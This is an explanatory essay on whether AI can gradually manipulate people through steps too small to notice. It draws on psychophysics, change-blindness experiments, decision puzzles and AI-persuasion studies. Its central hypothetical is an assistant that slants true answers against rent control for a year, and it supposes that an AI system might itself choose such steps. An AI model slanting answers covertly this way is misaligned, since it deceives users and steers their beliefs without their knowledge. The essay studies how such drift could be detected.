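# Gradual manipulation by AI below the threshold of human notice, and how to detect it

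## The argument that small steps can add up unseen

Gradual manipulation steers people's beliefs or surroundings through changes that are each too small to notice but add up to a large one. AI raises a particular form of this concern because a chatbot can talk with the same person every day for months, usually with nobody else reading the conversation.

Suppose someone uses an AI assistant every day, and it slants its answers slightly against rent control. Everything it says is true, but it mentions the finding that rent control reduces building a little more often than the finding that it keeps tenants in their homes, and it tends to put the drawbacks before the benefits. On any given day, the user would find nothing to object to. After a year, she opposes a policy she used to favour and believes she worked it out for herself. This case is invented, but Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth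 AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something close to it for eight weeks and found that attitudes shifted by only 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely values spread).

For the year to end as it does in the story, five things have to be true:

1. A large change divides into steps that the observer does not notice.
2. The observer compares the present with the recent past and loses the starting point.
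3. The steps add up. They do not fade or cancel.
4. An AI system has the means, and some cause, to push steadily one way.
5. No instrument is measuring the total.

A large shift can therefore occur unseen, but it does not follow that one has occurred.

In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), most of them at Google DeepMind, warned that long interactions allow subtler persuasion, in "small and sometimes unnoticeable increments", and that no human reviews the vast number of conversations in which this might happen. They gave this as a reason for precaution but did not measure whether the increments add up.

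### Steps, drift and manipulation

A step is one small change in a series, such as one slightly slanted answer or one slight dimming of a light. The total shift is the difference between the starting state and the present one. The rent-control case contains two series that are easy to confuse, the assistant's answers and the user's opinion. The answers could carry the same faint slant from January to December. Someone who compared the earliest answer with the latest would then find no shift, even though the user's opinion had been moving all year. If the slant instead grew from week to week, both series would have a total shift.

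Drift is a slow change in one direction, whatever its cause. It can be deliberate, with a company, a government or possibly the AI system itself choosing the steps because of where they lead. But much drift is unintended. A new version of a model might be slightly more negative about rent control because of an unplanned effect of a change in its training data, and a user's opinion might shift because she bought a flat. Whoever causes drift deliberately can adjust the size of each step to what the observer lets pass, and can push again after a setback. El-Sayed and colleagues make a related point about chatbots, whose back-and-forth with a user allows a manipulative strategy to adjust in real time. Unintended drift has no such control, so it may occasionally produce a jump that people notice. Measuring the total shift can show that a change occurred, but not whether it was deliberate.

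Manipulation steers people in ways they cannot readily see and judge, while persuasion gives them reasons they can inspect and, as Simon (2026) adds in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, reject. El-Sayed and colleagues, by contrast, treat persuasion as the umbrella term and divide it into rational persuasion, which relies on facts and sound reasons, and manipulation, which exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information. Philosophers also disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden. Daniel Susser and colleagues (2019) define it as both intentional and covert, while Klenk (2022) argues that some manipulation happens in the open. The definition that El-Sayed and colleagues chose for AI outputs mentions neither intention nor covertness, and one advantage of this is that one can apply it to a chatbot without first deciding whether a chatbot intends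 anything. Covertness is hard to leave out when discussing gradual influence, though, because the whole argument depends on people not noticing the influence.

The slanted assistant is hard to classify as either persuasion or manipulation. Each answer offers true facts and reasonable arguments, and on its own would pass as persuasion, or simply as information. The user cannot see the rule by which the assistant selects facts, which shows up only across many answers. So a series of answers can be manipulative even though no single answer is. If the assistant had announced in January that it would argue against rent control all year, the same answers would count as persuasion.

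### Why the conclusion needs all five premises

Some changes do not divide. A city council either passes rent control or votes it down, and residents hear about it. There is also a less obvious way for the division to fail. A step may have to reach a certain size before it does anything. If an argument too faint to notice is also too faint to move anyone, then slicing the push finely enough to hide it leaves nothing to add up. The argument needs the size at which a step starts to work to lie below the size at which people notice it, and nothing guarantees that it does. (The slicing need not run through time, incidentally. Word choice, order, examples and omissions within one answer can each carry a little of the slant.)

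The size of the steps doesn't matter if the observer can still compare the present with the starting point. Suppose a user wrote down in January what she thought about rent control and why. If she reads the note in December, she can compare her original view with her current one, and the difference is large however gradually her view changed. The argument therefore requires a shifting baseline, meaning that the earlier view she uses for comparison also moves as her view changes.

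How far small steps add up depends on whether their effects last and whether they push in the same direction. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each day's answer from an AI moves a user 0.1 points against rent control on a 100-point scale of opinion. If nothing fades, she has moved 36.5 points after a year, enough to take a supporter well into opposition. If a tenth of the accumulated effect wears off each day, the total levels off at 1 point, where the daily loss equals the daily gain. If the steps last but point for or against at random, they typically leave her about 2 points from where she began (0.1 times the square root of 365). Proof that one answer moves people is therefore weak evidence of what a year of answers would do.

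There is fairly good evidence that AI systems can shift people's views, at least through open argument. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute compared frontier models with champion debaters and professional canvassers. Across nearly 20,000 conversations on policy issues, the models moved people's views about 5 points more than the humans did, according to the summary in Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026). But Tadepalli concludes that this ability has not carried over into real-world persuasion and that nobody has found evidence of it there, which is roughly what one should expect if the ability to persuade is not enough on its own.

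A steady push also needs a cause, and money is the most ordinary candidate. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro, 2026) argues that companies have growing economic incentives to build commercial influence into conversations with AI. In its two experiments, 2,012 people chose an e-book with the help of either a search engine or a chatbot. They did not know that the researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored and were promoting those titles. But a bookseller's motive only explains pushing a single sale. To push one opinion in the same direction for a year, a system needs a cause that lasts as long. Without one, its small influences will tend to scatter like the random steps in the illustration.

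Steps too small to notice individually are much easier to detect when they are added up. Suppose someone scores 365 of an assistant's answers for slant, the scores vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 1 for innocent reasons, and an operator has added 0.3 to every one. No single answer would look odd, but the average of 365 independent scores has a standard deviation of only about 0.05, so a shift of 0.3 is almost six times that size. This calculation assumes that the scorer knows what the average should be without the operator's change, which may well be the hard part. Financial auditors similarly have to consider misstatements together, even when each is too small to matter by itself.

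The five premises also have to hold for the same change and the same observer. Studies showing that people miss a slowly dimming lamp, that they forget how their surroundings used to look, and that chatbots win arguments don't together prove the argument, because they come from different settings. Applying evidence from one setting to another requires a reason to think it transfers. For example, a lamp stays at whatever level someone sets it, so its steps add up perfectly, but opinions may not behave that way.

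### Undetectable, unnoticed and untraced changes

The word "unseen" covers three different situations. The first is a difference too small for anyone to perceive. The just noticeable difference is the smallest difference that a person detects at a stated success rate. If two lamps differ in brightness by far less than that, they look identical however closely a person compares them. Telling them apart takes an instrument or the average of a great many judgements.

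People miss other differences that are large enough to see, because they are attending to something else or never see the two states together. A direct comparison shows whether a change is of this kind. If a user is startled to see her January opinion beside her December one, the change was detectable all along and she had failed to notice it. A large total shift will nearly always be of this kind, so the argument relies more on the lost starting point and the missing instrument than on the limits of the senses.

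People also sometimes notice a change without tracing it to its cause. The user may know that she no longer favors rent control but attribute this to an article she read or to getting older. Strictly speaking, the argument's conclusion is false in her case, because she has noticed the shift, but the manipulation has still worked. Reminding her what she thought in January wouldn't help, because she already remembers. It would help to compare her views with those of similar people who spent the year without the assistant.

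Much confusion comes from proving one of these claims and concluding another. People who cannot tell two stimuli apart in an experiment might still notice a large change in their own politics, and people who misstate in a survey why they changed their minds may still have known that they changed them.

### The frog in slowly heated water

The usual image for this is a frog. The story goes that a frog dropped into boiling water jumps out, but one put in cool water over a low flame stays there until it dies.

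The story has some experimental support. In 1869 the German physiologist Friedrich Goltz heated water from 17.5 °C to 56 °C in about ten minutes. A frog whose brain he had removed stayed where it was, while an intact one tried to escape at 25 °C. In 1872 Heinzmann reported heating both brainless and intact frogs far more slowly, from about 21 °C to 37.5 °C over some 90 minutes, and found that even an intact frog made no attempt to leave. Carl Fratscher got the same result in 1875 with a rise of 18 °C over two and a quarter hours. In another of his trials the flame was larger for the last few minutes, and that frog became agitated and tried to get out. Reviewing this work in 1888, William Sedgwick attributed the disagreement to the different rates of heating.

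Modern biologists mostly call the story false. Guevara-Molina, Gomes and Camacho (2020), in *Effects of dehydration on thermoregulatory behavior and thermal tolerance limits*, heated young bullfrogs one at a time in a metal container with a half-open lid. All 15 fully hydrated frogs climbed out, at an average body temperature of 35.9 °C. The heating rate, from 0.17 to 0.87 °C a minute, had no discernible effect on that temperature. Guevara-Molina, Gomes and Warkentin (2025), in *Heat-Induced Hatching*, found much the same in treefrog embryos, which hatch early to escape a warming egg. Stronger or weaker heating did not change the temperature at which they left.

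This does not fully rule out the nineteenth-century results. Fratscher's slowest trials warmed the water by about 0.13 °C a minute, more slowly than any trial in the bullfrog experiment, which also used a dry container. UC Santa Barbara's *Adapting to the Heat* describes a possible mechanism involving TRPA1, a heat-sensing protein. It responds less when the temperature rises slowly, because a feedback process switches it off about as fast as the warmth switches it on. The researchers suspect that something similar happens in frogs, so frogs might still fail to escape from water that is heated slowly enough.

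The frog is a misleading illustration of the five-premise argument, though, because the bullfrogs responded to the level of heat and not to the size of the latest increase. An animal with a fixed limit does not need to remember how warm it was an hour ago, and heating it in smaller steps does not stop it from reacting at the limit. Such a limit can come late. Other hydrated frogs in the same study lost the ability to right themselves at an average of 36.8 °C, less than a degree above the point of escape. The limit can also fail, as it did for eight of the 15 severely dehydrated frogs, which stayed in the container and died. People have limits of this kind for heat and pain. It is hard to say what would serve as a limit for the slant of an assistant's answers about rent control, where a user has little to compare today's answer with except the answers she remembers.

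## How small a difference people can tell apart

The senses are the easiest way to test the first premise, that a large change can be divided into steps nobody notices. An experimenter can change a light or a weight by a known amount and count how often people notice. Psychologists have done this for nearly two centuries, in a field called psychophysics.

### Weber's law

In the 1830s the German physiologist Ernst Weber had people lift two weights, one after the other, and judge which was heavier. According to Macmillan's *Psychophysics*, a textbook chapter, a typical subject could just tell 15 grams from 15.5, but starting from 90 grams needed 93. In both cases the gap was a thirtieth of the lighter weight. For the lengths of two lines it was a hundredth. Weber's general law is

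jnd = k × M

where jnd is the just noticeable difference, M is the size of the original stimulus and k is the Weber fraction. People notice proportions, not amounts, which is why a phone lighting up is obvious in a dark cinema and invisible in a bright arena.

Textbooks by Griggs and Myers (2024) take their fractions from Teghtsoonian's *On the exponents in Stevens' law and the constant in Ekman's law* (1971). The table adds Weber's own results.

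| What people compare | Weber fraction | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch (frequency of a tone) | 0.3% | Teghtsoonian, in Myers |
| Length of lines | 1% | Weber, in Macmillan |
| Weight | 2% | Teghtsoonian, in Griggs and Myers |
| Weight | 3.3% | Weber, in Macmillan |
| Loudness | 5% | Teghtsoonian, in Griggs |
| Brightness | 8% | Teghtsoonian, in Griggs and Myers |

These figures are less exact than they look. There are already two for weight, and *October 22, 1850*, a set of course notes from Appalachian State University, gives a third, 4%. *The origins of money*, a study of Bronze Age currency, reports that weight has no fixed Weber fraction. The measured fraction depends on the method, the range of weights, the person's practice and even whether they jiggle the object.

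The law also fails at the extremes. Near the faintest light or sound that people can detect, they need a proportionally larger change than it predicts. *Weber’s Law as the emergent phenomenon of choices based on global inhibition* recounts that Fechner, who turned Weber's finding into a mathematical theory of sensation, proposed adding a constant, so that the formula becomes jnd = kM + c. The constant hardly matters for a strong stimulus, but when M falls to c/k, the fraction jnd/M is double what it would be without the constant. Someone slowly dimming a light can therefore take proportionally bigger steps without being noticed as the room gets dark.

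Nizami suggests in *Sensation-growth equations for non-zero threshold sensation* that a close fit to Weber's law may be the exception. One common departure is the "near miss", in which the just noticeable difference grows with the stimulus, but less than proportionally. *How animals discriminate between stimulus magnitudes*, a meta-analysis, describes it in birds and mammals judging the intensity of sounds. If a sound grows by a constant percentage at each step, the increases become easier to notice as it gets louder, so anyone trying to hide the change would have to lower the percentage. The first premise doesn't depend on Weber's law being exact, because it only requires the just noticeable difference to be greater than zero, which nobody in this literature doubts.

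### A threshold is a success rate

Griggs explains that the share of people's "yes" answers rose gradually as the stimulus or the difference grew, without the sharp threshold that early psychophysicists had expected. Researchers therefore had to pick a point on that curve to call the threshold. Textbooks usually pick the difference that people report half the time. If the task is to choose the heavier of two weights, guessing is right 50% of the time, so a common choice is 75% correct, midway between guessing and perfection. *A review of human sensory dynamics*, written for models of how people drive, puts the usual range at 65 to 80%.

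Signal detection theory explains why the curve is gradual. Lifting the same bag twice does not produce exactly the same sensation, because the nervous system adds random noise. A slightly heavier bag produces a slightly stronger sensation on average, but noise can make the lighter bag feel heavier in any one comparison. *A unified framework for perceived magnitude and discriminability of sensory stimuli* (Zhou, Duong and Simoncelli, 2024) describes a change as detectable when it alters a person's internal response by more than the noise does.

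For a choice between two stimuli, the chance of a correct answer is

P(correct) = Φ(d′/√2)

Here d′ is the gap between the two average sensations divided by the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ(z) is the share of the standard normal distribution below z. A success rate of 75% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.95. Halving the physical difference halves d′ to about 0.48 and lowers the success rate to 63%, which is still above the 50% expected from guessing. This calculation and those that follow are illustrations, which assume that the noise is normal and equal for both stimuli, that comparisons are independent, and that small physical differences produce proportional differences in sensation.

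Someone who makes 100 comparisons at half a just noticeable difference should therefore get about 63 right, compared with 50 by luck alone. Luck would produce a score of 59 or more less than 5% of the time, but this person would reach it in about five out of six sets of 100. They may feel throughout that they are guessing. At a tenth of a just noticeable difference, the success rate is under 53%, and equally good evidence would take about 2,400 comparisons. Collecting this evidence requires repeating the same comparison many times and keeping score, which people can't do in ordinary life, where each step happens once.

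Ordinary life also doesn't force a choice. Whether people say that something has changed depends on how much evidence they want first. Griggs gives the example of reading an X-ray for a faint spot that might be cancer. If two readers have equally good eyes, the one who needs less evidence will catch more cancers but also send more healthy patients for unnecessary tests. Suppose an observer is strict enough to report "heavier" for only 5% of identical pairs. With a real difference of half a just noticeable difference, that observer would report it in only about 10% of cases, but would answer correctly 63% of the time if forced to choose.

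The evidence is mixed on whether a change that people don't notice can still affect them. *The “What” and “How” of Pantomime Actions* reports that when people reach out to grasp an object, the opening of the hand adjusts to differences in size too small for them to judge consciously. Some researchers dispute this and think that the fingers are aiming at positions, not responding to size. Griggs reports that laboratory studies find perception without awareness, but that it is short-lived and has no lasting effect on behaviour, and that there is no reliable evidence of subliminal persuasion. This is some evidence against the idea that influence still works when it is divided into small enough steps. It doesn't settle the case of a slanted chatbot, though, because a user can read every word of the chatbot's answers and miss only the slant.

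### How small steps compound

Suppose a bag gets 1% heavier every day, and the just noticeable difference for weight is 2%, meaning that people judge a difference of that size correctly 75% of the time. Each day's increase is then half a just noticeable difference. Because the increases compound, the weight doubles in about 70 days instead of 100 (1.01⁷⁰ ≈ 2). The number of steps needed for a doubling varies greatly between senses. At half a just noticeable difference per step, a light doubles in intensity in 18 steps, while a tone takes about 460 to double in frequency, or rise by an octave.

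Doubling a stimulus does not generally double the sensation. According to Griggs, a light needs eight or nine times its original intensity to look twice as bright, which would take about 55 of those steps. But doubling an electric shock makes it feel about ten times as strong.

If the strict observer from the earlier example lifted yesterday's bag and today's side by side each morning for 70 days, they would report an increase on about seven mornings. If the bag never changed, they would still report an increase on three or four mornings. So people may well notice some of the steps, but they have little reason to trust those reports more than their false alarms.

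The change is much easier to detect if the person keeps the original bag for comparison. After two days, today's bag differs from the original by a full just noticeable difference, and a person making a single forced choice between them would be right 75% of the time. That rises to about 91% after four days and 98% after six.

### The self-torturer and the cups of coffee

Philosophers and economists have studied the same structure as a problem about choice. In *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (1956), the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce questioned the usual assumption that indifference is transitive, meaning that someone indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, must also be indifferent between A and C. *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic* (Suzuki, 2010) quotes his counterexample, in which a person prefers coffee with one cube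 of sugar to coffee with five. The person is given 401 cups, running from one cube to five, each with a hundredth of a cube more than the last. They will be indifferent between any two neighbouring cups but not between the first and the last.

Luce's alternative is a semiorder, in which a person prefers x to y only if x is better by more than some margin:

x is preferred to y if and only if u(x) > u(y) + δ

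Here u measures how good each option is for the person, and δ is the margin. If δ is 1 and three cups have values of 0, 0.8 and 1.6, the drinker is indifferent between the first and second and between the second and third, but prefers the third to the first. These preferences are not irrational, because being unable to tell two options apart, unlike equality, doesn't carry over from one pair to the next.

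Warren Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990) applies the problem to pain. Someone wears a device that passes an electric current through the body, with a dial that runs from 0 to 1,000. After a period of trying the settings freely, the wearer may advance the dial by one setting a week, for $10,000 each time, but can never turn it back. Adjacent settings feel the same, so each week the wearer seems to get $10,000 for nothing. At setting 1,000, which takes a little over 19 years to reach, the pain is excruciating. In White's (2017) account, the wearer would then gladly return the whole $10 million to switch the device off. The wearer prefers the first setting to the last, even though they prefer each setting to the one before it.

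Quinn thought these preferences entirely natural, and argued that the wearer should adopt a reasonable plan at the start and keep to it, even when one more step looks attractive. Others think the description of the case is faulty. In *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005) suppose that the wearer records how each setting feels, in words such as "no discomfort" and "mild pain". The same setting may feel different on different occasions, so each setting has a probability for each description. If every two neighbouring settings had the same probabilities, settings 0 and 1,000 would too, and the wearer would feel no pain at the highest setting. So at least one step must change how the current feels, however small the steps are.

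I find no escape from that as a piece of logic.

It is weaker as a claim about what the wearer could find out. In one of Voorhoeve and Binmore's examples, the chance of slight discomfort rises from 18% at setting 10 to 19% at setting 11. Nobody would notice that difference by trying each setting once.

Comparing distant settings helps more. If the wearer cannot tell setting 20 from zero but can tell 21 from zero, comparing each with zero separates 20 from 21, although comparing them directly does not. Voorhoeve and Binmore describe a noisier version. Coming straight from zero, the wearer reports "very great pain" 49% of the time at setting 750 and 51% of the time at 751, but the difference disappears when the wearer moves between those two settings. Distant comparisons are good at revealing a large total change but much worse at identifying the step responsible, since by a standard calculation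 it would take over 7,000 reports at each setting to establish a gap of two percentage points reliably.

The puzzle remains even if the wearer can feel some of the steps, because a slight increase in pain might still seem worth accepting for $10,000. Voorhoeve and Binmore connect this to a shortcut that the psychologist Amos Tversky studied, in which people who compare two options ignore any respect in which they are similar and decide on the rest. Tversky gave people series of options that differed only slightly in the most important respect and more clearly in a lesser one. People chose between neighbouring options by the lesser respect, but their preference reversed when they compared the first and last options, where the important difference was too large to ignore. Voorhoeve and Binmore argue that rational people would revise their choices once they saw the shortcut's results. Someone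 can therefore notice a step in a gradual change and still accept it because it seems too small to matter.

The wearer can use the period of free experiment to learn what setting 300 or 1,000 feels like before the first payment, and so can choose a stopping point in advance. Someone whose assistant is slowly changing its answers gets no such preview, and may not know that the answers are changing.

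### Numbers, prices and opinions

Judgements of number also have Weber fractions. In *Effects of Presentation Type and Visual Control in Numerosity Discrimination*, people comparing two quantities of items had an average fraction of 0.10 when they saw both at once and 0.15 when they saw one after the other. With stricter control of the visual cues, these figures rose to 0.22 and 0.25. People were therefore less precise when they had to compare a quantity with one they remembered, even over the short interval of an experiment.

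Prices and package sizes have units that do not depend on the shopper, so an experimenter can vary them and measure how often people notice. The two thresholds would mean different things. Anyone who reads both labels can tell $2.00 from $2.02, so a price threshold reflects attention, memory and how much people care about two cents. Package size is closer to Weber's weights, because people also judge it by eye and hand. If a producer reduced a 500-gram packet by 1% ten times, it would end up holding about 452 grams, and each cut would be half a just noticeable difference, based on the 2% figure. Anyone who remembered the old printed weight could still detect the change by reading the new one.

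Opinions have no such unit. Suppose a survey scores support for rent control from 0 to 100, and someone moves from 80 to 79, a fall of 1.25%. If the survey scored opposition instead, the same shift would be from 20 to 21, a rise of 5%. A Weber fraction needs a scale with a true zero, as weight has, but zero support here means full opposition, not the absence of an opinion. Standard deviations do not solve this, because they compare the shift with how much views vary between people, which doesn't show whether the person who moved could notice it.

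"Below the threshold of notice" is only an analogy when it describes a belief, because a threshold for opinions can't be measured the way one for lights or weights can. Weber's subjects could lift both weights as often as the experiment required, but nobody can repeatedly compare last month's opinion with today's. Survey answers also vary for reasons unrelated to any change of mind. One could try to follow Luce, who built just noticeable differences into the measurement of preference, and define a unit of opinion as the smallest shift its holder can detect, but the same problems would apply.

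The assistant's answers are easier to test than the user's opinion. A researcher could write pairs of answers about rent control that differ in how much space they give to its drawbacks, and ask readers which answer in each pair is more hostile to rent control. The difference at which 75% of readers choose correctly would be a just noticeable difference for that kind of slant, among those readers and on that topic. This test would not measure how large a slant must be to change anyone's mind.

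## Slow changes that people miss in plain view

People can also miss changes many times larger than a just noticeable difference while looking straight at them. Psychologists call this change blindness. In the late 1990s, Daniel Simons and Daniel Levin showed people a short film in which a different person, in different clothes, took over the main role, and some viewers did not notice. In another of their demonstrations, people were talking to a stranger when a second stranger took the first one's place, and they often did not notice.

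Every demonstration published up to 2000 hid the change with an interruption, such as a film cut, a blink or a blank screen lasting about a tenth of a second. Researchers assumed that an interruption was necessary, because a change in a still scene produces a flicker or movement that draws the eye. The first premise is true only if people can miss a large change without an interruption because it happens slowly.

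### Photographs that change over twelve seconds

In *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption* (2000), Simons, Franconeri and Reimer showed people photographs of natural scenes in which one thing changed. In 58 photographs an object, such as the chimney of a house, appeared or disappeared. In another 64 an object or area changed colour. Each photograph dissolved from one version into the other over 12 seconds, in 144 steps so fine that the change looked continuous. The participants knew something was changing and were searching for it. At the end they clicked where they thought it had happened.

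Other groups saw the same pairs of photographs in different ways. The table gives the share of changes that each group located.

| How people saw the pictures | Objects added or removed | Colour changes |
|---|---|---|
| Instant switch from one version to the other | 97% | 92% |
| 12-second dissolve | 64% | 31% |
| Two still pictures with a quarter-second blank between them | 57% | 41% |
| One picture only, guessing what would change | 16% | 20% |

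The last row suggests that some of the successes were lucky. Suppose, as an illustration, that people who saw nothing change still clicked on the right place as often as the guessing group did. The share of changes they really found is then

(p − g) / (1 − g)

where p is the observed success rate and g is the guessing rate. For the dissolves this gives about 57% of the added or removed objects and only about 14% of the colour changes. The correction is rough, especially for colour, because the changes that people guessed most easily were also the ones they detected most often.

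Some of the added and removed objects may have been easier to notice because an object that is fading in or out is half transparent for a while, which looks odd in a photograph. Simons and colleagues ran the colour experiment partly to remove this clue, since a car that is turning from red to purple looks like an ordinary car throughout.

The altered area in the dissolves ranged from under 1% of the picture to about 12%, but larger areas were not reliably easier to detect, and neither were larger shifts in contrast or colour. With Weber's weights, however, a bigger difference is easier to feel. Simons and colleagues concluded that attention was the likely limit, because anyone attending to the right part of the picture could see the change happening. The dissolve removed only the sudden signal that would have drawn their attention there.

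This makes the first premise easier to satisfy than calculations based on just noticeable differences suggest. Someone who wants to hide a change may only need to make each step too small to attract an observer who is looking elsewhere, even if a careful observer could detect it.

### Why two snapshots can beat continuous watching

People detected 41% of colour changes when a blank separated two still pictures, but only 31% when the colour changed gradually in full view. With 12 people in each group, this difference only just reached statistical significance. David, Laloyaux and colleagues (2006), in *Change blindness to gradual changes in facial expressions*, found a larger gap in the same direction. Their participants searched photographs of three actors for a change in either the colour of something or one actor's expression. About 15% detected a gradual change within a single trial, a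 third of the rate with a blank screen. When the expression changed instantly, people identified 84% of the changes.

Simons and colleagues suggest that people use different strategies for the two tasks. People who expect a blank screen know that the first picture is about to vanish, so they try to memorise it, while people watching a dissolve memorise less because they trust that any visible change will catch their eye. Simons and colleagues call this explanation speculative, but one woman in a pilot study realised partway through that the changes weren't attracting her attention. From then on she studied each picture at the start, closed her eyes until the end of the film, and tried to remember the colours.

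A second reason is that less of a slow change happens between one glance and the next. Glances before and after a blank capture the whole change, while two glances three seconds apart during a 12-second dissolve capture only a quarter of it. Watching continuously provides more glances, but each differs less from the one before.

The experiments by Simons and colleagues were small, with nine people in the instant-switch group and 11 to 13 in each of the others. The changes took seconds rather than months, and the participants didn't know the places in the photographs. Familiarity might help people notice changes over longer periods, although it also gives them a reason to stop looking.

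### Larger studies and simpler scenes

In a later and much larger study, *A novel, semi-automatic procedure for generating slow change blindness stimuli*, Frey, Koenig and colleagues (2024) analysed responses from 923 people, each of whom watched one 20-second video of a cartoon scene. A large area near the centre, such as a car, slowly changed colour over 16 seconds. Up to three other things each changed within a second, so that viewers would have something to report. Although viewers knew that parts of the scene might change, only 12% reported the slow change, while they reported 44% of the quick ones.

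In three of the videos, a large area changed from yellow to orange and nobody noticed. The colours were not hard to tell apart, since nearly 80% of a new group reported the same change when Frey and colleagues sped it up.

This study also casts some doubt on the finding that the size of a change makes no difference. People noticed slow changes between distant colours on the colour wheel more often than changes between neighbouring ones. Almost nobody noticed yellow turning to orange, but about a quarter noticed a car or a floor turning from blue to yellow. Simons and colleagues had compared different objects in different photographs, where many things besides the size of the change could affect detection. Frey and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by using several pairs of colours in the same scenes. Size probably does matter, though most viewers still missed the change from blue to yellow.

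The quick changes could have distracted people, so another 58 viewers watched three videos each with only slow changes. They noticed 4 of 174 changes, or 2.3%. Practice didn't help much. In two further experiments, 132 people watched five videos in a row and could describe any changes after each one. Four of them noticed one slow change each, and the rest noticed none.

Even with a detection rate of only 2.3% per viewer, the probability that at least one of 100 independent viewers would notice the change is about 90%. This calculation assumes that all the videos were equally hard, but nobody noticed the change in some of them. One person's noticing also helps the others only if that person can tell them, which is easier for an audience watching the same film than for people who each talk to a chatbot in private.

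It is unclear whether viewers who have no reason to expect a change are even easier to fool. In *Slow change blindness from serial dependence*, Frey and Whitney (2026) showed people a cartoon living room with a large couch and told them only that they would answer a question about the picture. The couch changed hue for up to 40 seconds. Afterwards, 43 of the 198 people said they had noticed, so 78% had missed it. That is a smaller share than in the study of cartoon scenes, but the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. These viewers looked at one large object for up to twice as long and then answered a direct question about it, while those in the earlier study had to describe the change in their own words.

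### What people remember of a change they missed

A slow change would be no harder to detect than a quick one if people remembered the first state well and compared it with the last. To study what happens to that memory, Hollingworth and Henderson (2004), in *Sustained change blindness to incremental scene rotation*, showed people a scene that turned one degree at a time, with a brief blank between views. Half the participants were unaware of any change up to a rotation of 48 degrees, according to a summary in *Undetected changes in visible stimuli influence subsequent decisions* by Laloyaux, Devue and colleagues.

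After the scene had rotated 20 or 30 degrees without a person noticing, Hollingworth and Henderson returned it to its original position in a single step. Most people saw it move, so they could easily detect a difference of that size. The result also shows that their memory of the scene had shifted as it rotated, because someone who still remembered the original view would have found nothing unusual in seeing it again. This is a small version, over a few minutes at most, of the shifting baseline that the second premise requires.

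Hollingworth and Henderson's explanation, as Laloyaux and colleagues describe it, is that ignoring small differences is usually sensible. The eyes, head and body move constantly, and the brain corrects for these movements imperfectly, so most slight mismatches between one glance and the next come from the observer. To avoid constant false alarms, the brain registers a change in the world only when a mismatch reaches a certain size. It therefore misses slow changes, which stay below that size from one glance to the next.

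A change that people don't notice can still affect what they remember. Laloyaux and colleagues asked 49 students to memorise faces in eight scenes, without telling them that in four of the scenes an actor's expression would change over 12 seconds. Thirty-five noticed nothing unusual. After each scene, the students picked the face they had seen from five versions, which ran from the first expression to the last. When the face had changed, they most often chose the version three quarters of the way to the last, though they chose only the first version clearly less often. They were also less confident than after scenes in which nothing had changed. They may have vaguely sensed that something was off, but Laloyaux and colleagues acknowledge that people may instead simply remember the most recent part best, and guess more when every option resembles something they have seen.

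Frey, Koenig and colleagues (2024), in *Memory representations during slow change blindness*, tried to separate different kinds of memory. In their main experiment, 417 people watched a video of a scene in which a large area slowly changed colour. Only 3.4% noticed the change or gave an answer that might have meant they had. When the video ended, a cover hid the picture for just over a second. When the picture came back, people said whether the area had the same colour as just before the cover. Some people saw a plain grey cover, which leaves short-lived visual memories intact, and others saw a busy cartoon, which disrupts them.

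After the grey cover, people accepted the final colour more often than the first one. After the cartoon, they accepted both about equally often, but accepted a colour from a different part of the colour wheel less often. In a follow-up experiment, the area stayed one colour, and people who saw the cartoon accepted a similar colour they had never seen about as readily as the real one. Frey and colleagues concluded that people have a precise memory that fades quickly and a coarse one that lasts. By the end of a slow change, the precise memory of the start is gone, and the coarse one is too imprecise to distinguish the start from the end. The evidence for two separate memories is moderate, because the difference between the two covers was statistically clear in a first experiment with 205 people but not in the larger one.

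They also predicted that, if coarse memory is the problem, people should notice a slow change between two colours far enough apart for coarse memory to distinguish. The blue-to-yellow videos came close to testing this, and most viewers missed the change. Some may therefore have remembered the earlier colour well enough to detect the change but never compared it with the current one. A good memory of how things used to be may not help someone notice a slow change unless something prompts them to use it.

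*Illusion of visual stability through active perceptual serial dependence* (Manassi and Whitney, 2022) suggests that the problem begins even earlier, in what people see. Participants watched a 30-second film of a face growing older, then judged the age of a still face identical to the last one in the film. On average, they judged it to be about 20, while people who hadn't seen the film said 25 and a half. When the film ran backwards, viewers judged the final face to be 18, while people who saw only the still face said 13. Judgements moved 28% of the way back towards the start of the film when there was no visual noise over the pictures, and 42% when there was heavy noise.

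Manassi and Whitney attribute this to serial dependence, a tendency to see things as more like what one has just seen than they really are. The effect was strongest when the film was smooth. When the face aged in distinct jumps, the effect was weaker the fewer the jumps, even though the film began and ended with the same faces. It also disappeared for a test face much older than any in the film. But Manassi and Whitney did not ask whether people had noticed the ageing, so their study links small steps to a mistaken judgement and not directly to a failure to notice the change.

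Frey and Whitney tested that link with the couch. In the experiment that asked whether people had noticed a change, the colour they reported moved only about a third as far as the real one. After 40 seconds, their answers matched the couch's colour from roughly 27 seconds earlier, although the couch was still on the screen when the question appeared. In another experiment, the couch turned into a boat of the same colour at the moment of the question, and the lag mostly disappeared. Frey and Whitney take this as a sign that the brain blends an object's present colour with its recent past, and starts afresh when a new object appears. A simpler explanation is that people who think they know the couch's colour may answer from memory, whereas they have no memory of the boat. Frey and Whitney counter that keeping the couch on screen should have drawn people's attention to its current colour.

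These studies have conflicting findings about where the lag arises. In the rotation experiment, people's memory updated to match the changing scene, while in the Berkeley experiments, their perception lagged behind it. Either effect would shrink the difference between what a person sees now and what they compare it with.

### Walking in circles in virtual reality

In all these experiments the participant only had to look, but unnoticed changes can also control where a person goes. Redirected walking, a virtual-reality technique, uses them to let a user walk through a virtual world much larger than the room they are in. As the user walks straight ahead, the software turns the virtual scene very slightly to one side. The user turns to stay on the path they see, and so walks along a curve in the real room.

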